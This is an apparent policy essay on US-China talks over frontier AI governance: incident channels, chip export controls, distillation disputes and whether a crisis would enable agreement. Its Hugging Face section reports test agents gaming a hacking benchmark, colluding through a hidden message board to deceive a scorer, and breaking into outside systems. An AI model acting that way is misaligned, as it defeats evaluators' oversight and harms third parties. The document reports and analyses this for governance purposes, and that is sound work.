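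The disagreement depends largely on how much compute a dangerous model will need in the coming years. If it needs tens of thousands of chips for another decade, governments will have time to build a working verification system. If a few dozen will soon be enough, Koonin will be right about verification. Since nobody knows which will happen, the cheaper of Barnett's steps are worth taking now. Koonin himself supports confidential reporting to government by developers, and he would accept international agreements on narrow subjects such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems.

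### Questions to ask of a proposed scheme

A negotiator can test a proposal by asking its supporters for numbers and names.

- How many chips would a country need to break the limit within a year, and can anyone reliably find a site of that size?
- How soon would the other side discover a violation and respond, and would the cheater already have gained a decisive lead?
- Who can lower the ceiling when algorithms improve, and can one party block the change?
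- Which of the checks work today, and what would replace the others if they arrive late or fail?
- What would an inspector see that a competitor or an enemy could use?
- How does the scheme treat military sites, and what could an honest government do to clear itself of a false accusation?
- Who decides that a violation has occurred, and would the other governments really carry out the response they have promised?

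## Negotiating between the United States and China

No limit on frontier AI would work without the United States and China, so their talks are the best test of which obstacles matter. For each meeting, it helps to separate what both governments published from what officials said afterwards, because a government can quietly drop a promise that only the other side's officials mentioned in interviews.

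### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to compare views of the risks and did not seek a joint text. Each government published its own account of the meeting, at which the Americans had complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

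The United States also wanted China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts.

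The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is still the firmest commitment on AI between the two countries. Nobody can verify it, but neither government wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to cheat. The commitment does not cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, even though that software could mislead the person making the decision.

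### Beijing, May 2026

The clearest result of Trump's May visit to Beijing was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits, but the specific commitments on AI date from September. The Beijing visit did not soften the American position in public. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

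### Washington, September 2026

Bessent took the same position two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Yet he also proposed the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng's delegation in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent later told the news site Axios that the risks they discussed included uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

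Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, the day he received Xi in the Oval Office. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same meeting, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. The resulting dialogue and channel suited both leaders because they don't restrict anyone's AI development. The table compares the two official texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes side by side.

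| Subject | White House fact sheet | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Content | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

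Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list of results, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Four days later, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

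The dispute over the name could later make an agreement harder to draft. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and some of them want to ban it. If American officials use the term for all AI, a clause prohibiting superintelligence would be impossible to sign, and a clause regulating it could mean almost anything.

The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. The governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before they agreed how to use it. A week after the summit, Brown reported that Bessent planned to propose a process for notifying each other and thought Beijing would agree.

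### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out American aims on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met. He expected the two sides to share good practices on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

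The leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not record Trump agreeing. It records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention model testing or the incident channel.

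Trump spoke of joint guardrails for AI, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The article adds that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

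Even Bessent's remarks, quoted by Lawder and Chiacu, leave the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break the first rule but probably not the other two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

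The Shenzhen understanding may still be genuine, since Xi has often called for human control. But the Lima statement is a better foundation, because both governments published it. A negotiator could ask Beijing and Washington to publish the same sentence on military AI when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they cannot agree on one, they probably agreed on little in Shenzhen.

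### What an incident channel has to specify

If AI agents built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. A warning from Washington that the attack was an accident could stop them from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would have to include something Beijing could check, such as the addresses the agents were using and how to block them.

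There is little public information about the channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. As the table shows, these descriptions leave most questions about the channel open.

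| What the governments must settle | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count | "Serious" ones that threaten national security, with no threshold |
| Who sends and receives warnings | Nothing |
| How fast | "Prompt", with no deadline |
| How much detail | Nothing |
| What happens after a warning | Nothing |

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a useful model for deciding which AI incidents require notification. It applies when radioactive material crosses or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. A similar test for AI would cover agents attacking foreign computers but leave out many domestic failures. It might leave out OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, unless the governments decided that a platform with users worldwide counts as foreign territory. It would also leave out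 a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory but had not yet acted abroad, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Making each government responsible for reporting on "its models" works for closed models, because the developer can see how customers use them, but it works badly for open-weight ones. If criminals in a third country run a Chinese model on their own computers, the developer and the Chinese government may not know. The country where the computers are would be better placed to report, but it might not belong to the reporting channel.

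A government cannot pass on information about an incident until its companies report it. No federal law gives American developers a general duty to report frontier AI incidents. California and New York require reports, but these go to the states. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, so Beijing might learn of an incident long before Washington did. A reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the incident. Anthropic, for example, did not discover a January break-in until August.

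The victim will often notice first, so each side also needs the right to ask whether an attack is coming from the other's models and to get an answer within a fixed time. Without that right, the channel would depend entirely on the country whose models are carrying out the attack to report it.

Under the nuclear convention, countries are asked to report the time, place and nature of an accident at once, and its cause and likely course as these become known. An AI version could start with which systems are affected and how to block the agents. The real secrets are the model's weights and training methods, which the other side does not need for its defense.

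A communication channel works only if someone with authority responds when a message arrives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A political dispute can also close a channel. In August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight forms of cooperation, including military and climate talks, because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

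Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular drills would help, because the staff would know each other and a message would not itself cause alarm. It also matters which ministries run the channel. Bessent and He are economic officials, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This gives AI a regular place on the agenda and negotiators with access to both leaders. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a tariff dispute should not delay a warning about a runaway model.

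### Chips and the November rule

The talks leave out the subject that divides the two countries most, the American export controls that restrict which AI chips China may buy. The best chip available to Chinese buyers under licence is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own.

Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Data centres now need licences for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen.

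*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Washington may therefore do more to slow Chinese developers than it has ever asked American developers to do to slow themselves.

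American officials see this as a safety policy as well as an economic one. In the Axios interview, Bessent said that Chinese open models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that anyone can import them "without guardrails". After Shenzhen, he argued that an American lead is the best defence against the use of dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. When Axios asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." On this view, the laboratories are responsible for the safety of American models, and Washington has nothing to exchange with Beijing except warnings about accidents.

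Beijing sees US export controls on chips as an attempt to keep China behind. If the two countries agreed to limit development while the controls were in place, a temporary American lead would become permanent. China could reasonably ask for access to chips in return for accepting a limit, but the United States would have reason to fear that China would take the chips and break the limit.

Export controls change the bargaining, as the invented payoffs used earlier to compare racing with restraint illustrate. Suppose both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. If each is equally likely to win a race, both prefer restraint, with a payoff of 6, to racing, with an expected payoff of 4.3. If the controls raise the United States' chance of winning to 70%, its expected payoff from racing rises to 6.3, so it prefers to race. China's falls to 2.3, so it wants restraint more than before.

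A deal is still possible, because China would gain about 3.7 from restraint and the United States would lose only about 0.3. China could offer a concession that covered the American loss and still be much better off. But this requires the two governments to agree on each side's odds of winning the race. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, both will race. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and few officials in Beijing are likely to negotiate on that assumption.

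Export controls also affect verification. The remote-access rule gives data centres abroad a reason to find out and record who uses their chips, and inspectors could use those records under a later agreement. But the controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which foreign inspectors cannot track without China's help.

### Distillation

The two countries have a similar dispute over distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American capabilities. China replied that Washington wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press report *A global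 AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026).

American developers have some grounds to complain of theft when Chinese competitors copy their models. A company that spends billions on a model loses part of its advantage if a competitor can copy it cheaply, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But Chinese officials can fairly reply that American developers also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission.

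The dispute over distillation hinders cooperation against misuse. The United States and China would both benefit from sharing signs that an attacker is spreading a plan across several models. Yet developers detect attackers and distillers in similar ways, such as by looking for groups of linked accounts that send unusual requests. An American company that explained its methods to Chinese partners would teach possible distillers how to avoid detection. The two sides could instead share only the identifying details of a particular attacker and keep their detection methods secret.

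### How Beijing heard the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions.

Beijing responded to the second part. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. But Beijing did not reject all talks. The day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

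Amodei's plan to limit China's access to chips before negotiating makes sense from an American point of view. If the United States slowed down while China had all the chips it wanted, China would catch up, and the United States would have to speed up again. From China's point of view, the plan weakens it before inviting it to negotiate. Each side wants the other to take the first risk. They could reduce this problem by trading in small steps, such as a few chip licences for some verified information about data centres, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

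Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be almost impossible but was not necessary. In her view, the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. They have arguably created that space, and their officials could now use it for technical work.

### What rivals could do without trust

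Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors suggested that rivals could work together on verification methods and shared protocols. The table applies their three tests to several kinds of work that the United States and China might attempt. The ratings are rough, and the details of a project could change them.

| Joint work | Advances dangerous abilities? | Exposes secrets? | Openings for sabotage? |
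|---|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting tests and incidents | No | Few | Few |
| Methods for checking compute | Hardly | Few, if tested on ordinary chips | Some, since a partner could hide a flaw in the tools |
| Tests of open-weight models | Hardly, if they leave out weapons | Few | Few |
| Tests of whether models help make pathogens | Yes, if the questions leak | Many | Some |
| Research into how models work | Possibly | Some | Few |
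| Training methods that make models safer | Often, since they can also make models more useful | Many | Some |

The work in the first row could begin immediately. A common form for reporting incidents would also provide much of what the channel lacks. For compute checks, each side could build its own tools from a published design and inspect the other's, so neither would have to trust the other's hardware.

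Either country can share some safety methods without an agreement. In December 1962 John McNaughton, an American defence official, publicly described the locks the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. An American or Chinese laboratory could likewise publish a method for shutting down runaway AI agents. It would lose little if a rival used the method, since a rival's accident could harm both countries.

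The governments could also agree in advance on which model behaviours both would treat as warning signs of danger, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or acquiring money without permission. Each would write its own list, and they would keep the items that appeared on both. Because the lists would describe what models do, a government could write one without revealing how its own models work. Uncontrolled agents and serious cyberattacks would probably be on both lists, since both governments have already raised them, while political rumours would be only on China's.

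A list of warning signs agreed by the two governments would have to be quite exact. "A model resists shutdown" could mean that it once ignored an instruction in a test or that it attacked its operators. The two sides could try out the wording on past incidents with public records, and keep only the signs on which their experts independently reached the same verdict. The list would not oblige anyone to stop development, but when a sign appeared, neither government could easily claim that it had never considered that sign important.

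### Which obstacle explains which result

Rivalry best explains why the talks have produced no limit on development. Trump did not want a limit, and the United States was tightening chip controls while its officials spoke of shared risks. His low estimate of the danger contributed, but a more worried president might also have raced if he expected China to continue development. Several companies had asked for limits, and the leaders met three times in seven months, so neither company opposition nor the lack of a forum explains the result. The talks never got far enough for the difficulty of verification or the opacity of the models to become an obstacle.

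The incident channel is vague partly because of rivalry, since a government that reports an incident exposes a weakness. But even close allies would need a shared definition of danger, a reporting deadline and a designated contact. The United States also could not promise fast warnings to anyone while its own developers have no federal duty to report. Removing these obstacles would improve the channel even if the rivalry stayed the same.

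The lack of an agreement on military AI is harder to explain. Nobody can easily check whether a weapon's software waits for human approval, and rivals have good reason to doubt each other's word. But the same was true of nuclear command in 2024, and the United States and China still published a statement. The difference may be that both countries see a possible gain in automating drones and air defences, but none in automating a nuclear launch. That again suggests rivalry is the obstacle, though officials may not have had time to agree on a text.

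Rivalry is also a suspiciously convenient explanation, because people blame it when talks fail and say the agreement did not matter enough for rivalry to prevent it when they succeed. A negotiator should therefore decide beforehand what result would count against it. A good test for Miami would be a short annex to the September texts, with a definition of an incident, a contact on each side and a deadline of, say, 24 hours. None of this would slow either country's developers or reveal a model's design. If the governments accept the annex, the missing details were mostly unfinished work. If they have the time and the drafts and still refuse, their rivalry now blocks even the least demanding kind of cooperation.

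## Whether a crisis would remove the obstacles

The talks between the United States and China have produced no limit on frontier AI, and some people think only a disaster will. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that states will cooperate once doing nothing is clearly worse for them than coordinating, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. Such a crisis might come from AI failures that freeze financial markets, or from a model that escapes human control. They do not want a crisis and call preparing for one "second-best", but they expect well-prepared governments to get better rules out of it.

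### How a crisis could break a deadlock

In ordinary times, a few ministries, companies or governments can each block a rule that would help everyone else. A crisis leaves them less time to object and raises the political price of objecting. The opportunity is short, because attention moves on and opponents regroup. Chatham House identifies four factors that help changes outlast the emergency:

- Leaders present the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
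- Someone whose authority others accept can make decisions quickly.
- Laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist, because crises speed these up but rarely create them.
- The main governments and companies have enough reason to keep the new rules afterwards.

The paper draws these factors from three crises. The table adds some dates to its account.

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed |
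|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20, the Financial Stability Forum | G20 leaders met two months after Lehman Brothers failed and created the Financial Stability Board five months later; new American banking law and the Basel III capital rules took about two years |
| WannaCry ransomware, May 2017 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a few months old | A researcher stopped the spread within a day; Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks; very little changed internationally |
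| COVID-19, from 2019 | The World Health Organization, with no power to enforce its advice | Governments mostly acted separately; a Pandemic Agreement came in 2025, five years after the emergency began, with weak or non-binding terms |

The amount of harm does not explain these results. COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 to 36.3 million, yet it produced far weaker rules than the financial crisis did. According to Chatham House, the difference arose because the banking failures hit all the major economies at once and officials understood how they spread. Governments argued about where COVID-19 came from and whom to blame for it.

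WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits to state hackers. This is generous, because a UN expert group had already recommended in 2015 that states should not attack critical infrastructure, and the group's successor failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after WannaCry.

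A bigger weakness is that none of the three crises required a leading power to give up an advantage over its main rival. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer comparison. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones. But both kept building weapons, and their first limits on strategic arms took almost ten years. After Chernobyl, too, states agreed on ways to communicate much faster than they agreed on limits. They adopted the convention on notifying each other of accidents five months after the explosion, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how they run their reactors, came only in 1994.

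### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 allow a modest test of the argument. The best account of the July break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but these agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the shared store from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

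Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking in, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They organised large projects to deceive it, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July this work turned into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. As far as METR could tell, it was pointless, because OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat.

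METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the agents' later break-in to the company's own systems, and could redact non-public information. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts.

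The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The harm also did not fall on both powers. Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved. The same was true of an earlier episode, in which OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times.

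This was a poor candidate for a turning point by Chatham House's criteria. It happened in a field with respected experts, but it did not hurt the major powers equally, and no international body was ready to deal with it. It can show how governments react to a serious warning, but not how they would react to a catastrophe.

### What the break-in changed

In response to the break-in, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Amodei cited the incident in his September call to slow down. But OpenAI kept releasing more capable models. By early September it had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

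California's response had the most legal force. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

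The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Counting one violation for each of 80 incidents would bring the total to $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The orders Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, matter more. The suit relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisances, so California did not need to wait for a new AI law.

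The break-in led to inquiries by senators of both parties and a Senate hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes how the discussion turned to China. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents run loose. The senators agreed that the incident was serious, but it left open whether the United States could risk slowing down. Congress still has not required developers to report such incidents.

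Other responses came after the break-in but did not result from it. The White House completed its framework for testing new models in early August, but Trump had ordered it on 2 June, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The break-in does not seem to have changed the framework much, since Axios's sources said the final version contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. China published the third version of its safety framework in September, but the first two had also appeared in September.

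The dialogue between the two governments is harder to classify. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials were already discussing guardrails in May. By 21 July they were planning the September talks but had no final agenda (Quartz, 2026). In early September, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, described the agent incidents as adding urgency. According to the report, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information.

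The break-in therefore probably influenced what the governments discussed, including the incident channel, but it did not prompt the talks. Even that influence is hard to isolate, because the UK institute's incident with Mythos 5 happened in the same month. The older disputes also continued. The United States urged the G20 to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, and Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) shows that China and the United States were still quarrelling over distillation on 10 September.

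As with WannaCry, most of the consequences were domestic. This fits the Chatham House argument that an event affecting the powers unequally will lead to little international change. But the argument is hard to disprove if its supporters can always say afterwards that a crisis that produced no agreement lacked the right conditions. They could make it easier to test by saying in advance which events should produce an agreement, and how soon.

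### Ways a crisis could make agreement harder

A crisis may convince a government that it needs to beat its rival. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner) reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's first response to the Hugging Face break-in was to monitor the situation. The cases differ in other ways (OpenAI's agents had already stopped, for example), but the contrast suggests that Washington acts faster when it sees a foreign adversary behind an incident.

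An event that shows AI is dangerous may also show that it is powerful. A defence ministry reading that 700 agents had organised their own attack could easily draw both conclusions. With the invented payoffs used earlier, racing alone beat mutual restraint, worth 6, only while the chance of catastrophe, *p*, was below 10%. Suppose a crisis also persuades a government that winning is worth 15 instead of 10. Racing alone is then worth 15(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 15 − 45*p*, which exceeds 6 whenever *p* is below 20%. If the same crisis raised the government's estimate of *p* from 5% to 15%, it would still be tempted to race.

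Governments may also disagree about what happened, as they did over the origin of COVID-19. If banks, airlines and government networks all failed in the same week, while their engineers were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, many people would suspect AI even without evidence that it had caused the failures.

One government might blame a crisis on AI, another on foreign hackers and a third on careless engineers. Each explanation would call for a different agreement, and only the first would support a limit on frontier AI. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations to establish the cause, but accept that an explanation will rarely convince everyone.

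Even when the cause is clear, rules written in a hurry can be bad. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2015 an appeals court found that the government had exceeded the law by collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Chatham House notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say. Rules made after an AI crisis could similarly favour the states that already have frontier developers. They might also address only the most recent accident. For example, better isolation of hacking tests would have helped in July but would not prevent the theft of model weights.

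The most serious objection to waiting is that the first crisis large enough to move governments might be one they cannot recover from. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that the recent incidents were warning shots and that "next time, we may not be so lucky". Waiting works only if a smaller disaster comes first and governments learn from it. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the first decisive crisis had a 20% chance of being irreversible, and half of the survivable ones led to an agreement, waiting would produce an agreement 40% of the time and an irreversible disaster 20% of the time.

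### Which obstacles would remain

A crisis could most plausibly help by narrowing disagreement about the danger, but it would have to be strong evidence. To move from a 2% estimate of catastrophe to 10%, a government would have to think the event more than five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A sceptic can say that agents with hacking skills and impossible tasks were bound to cheat, so the break-in is little evidence about extinction. Two months after it, Trump called the danger a hoax. The response would also depend on the kind of crisis. A pathogen made with AI would probably lead to rules on misuse, but governments might still ignore loss of control.

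A crisis could also weaken the companies' resistance to regulation, since few politicians want to defend a firm whose product has just hurt people. But governments would still need the companies' knowledge, probably more urgently than before. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Governments had leverage over the banks in 2008 because the banks needed public money, but an AI company with plenty of cash might not need rescuing.

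Weak institutions can gain money and powers quickly in a crisis if they already have competent staff and the right members, as the Financial Stability Board did when it grew out of an existing forum. Today's network of AI institutes does not include China. A crisis could persuade Washington and Beijing to let their experts work together, but it could not quickly give those experts the experience that comes from years of working together.

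Of these obstacles, a crisis would change the opacity of the models least. After an accident, investigators may get transcripts that a company would otherwise have kept secret, as METR did. But they would learn about only one failure of one group of models, and they still couldn't predict how the next model would behave. A crisis might persuade governments to pay for checks on compute, but it wouldn't make those checks work any sooner.

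A crisis could ease or worsen the rivalry between two countries. If an uncontrolled AI system damaged both and neither could plausibly blame the other, the crisis could lead them to cooperate. If the system came from one country and mostly hurt the other, the victim would probably ask for compensation or retaliate before it discussed common limits.

### What governments can prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before they are needed. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had a full draft years before enough countries were willing to sign. An AI draft could have separate parts, so that a cyberattack would activate the clauses on reporting and shutting down agents without reopening the argument about military AI. It should also state which events would activate it, because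 agreeing on a threshold will be much harder once someone is accused of crossing it.

They also propose giving the AI institutes a formal role in emergencies and forming teams of experts who can work across borders, starting with allies, perhaps through the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. This is practical, but Beijing would have little reason to believe an allied team that blamed a Chinese model, just as Washington would have little reason to believe a team of Chinese officials.

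Aviation offers a better model for rival countries. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it may send representatives. American investigators took part under these rules after a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022. China had still not published a final report three years later, so the arrangement does not guarantee openness. A similar arrangement for AI could let the victim's country lead the investigation and the developer's country send representatives, with a deadline for publishing the basic facts.

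According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that such investigators first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. Governments could write the access investigators need into law now, so that they would not depend on a company's invitation, as METR did in July.

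They also need officials who can act on the findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Training these officials costs little compared with a halt in development, and they would be useful even without a crisis.

### Signs that a government has changed its mind

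To judge what a crisis has changed, a negotiator needs a record of what each government was refusing beforehand. The United States might have been refusing a federal duty to report incidents and any international limit on its developers, and China might have been refusing inspectors at its data centres. If a government accepts one of these after the crisis, and its officials give the crisis as their reason, its willingness has probably changed. A new dialogue is weaker evidence, especially if the two sides were already planning it.

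If both countries accept limits on their own developers after a crisis, they have probably come to see the danger as shared. A change in position by only the country that suffered may mean that the crisis made it angrier without making an agreement more likely. Governments' actions are better evidence than their speeches, because a government may blame its rival in public while its experts quietly exchange data.

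The last sign, whether governments keep their promises, takes time to appear. Governments promise a great deal in the weeks after a disaster, when refusing looks irresponsible. A year later, the negotiator can check whether they have hired the inspectors, paid for the monitoring and kept the limit in force after a developer complained that it was falling behind competitors.
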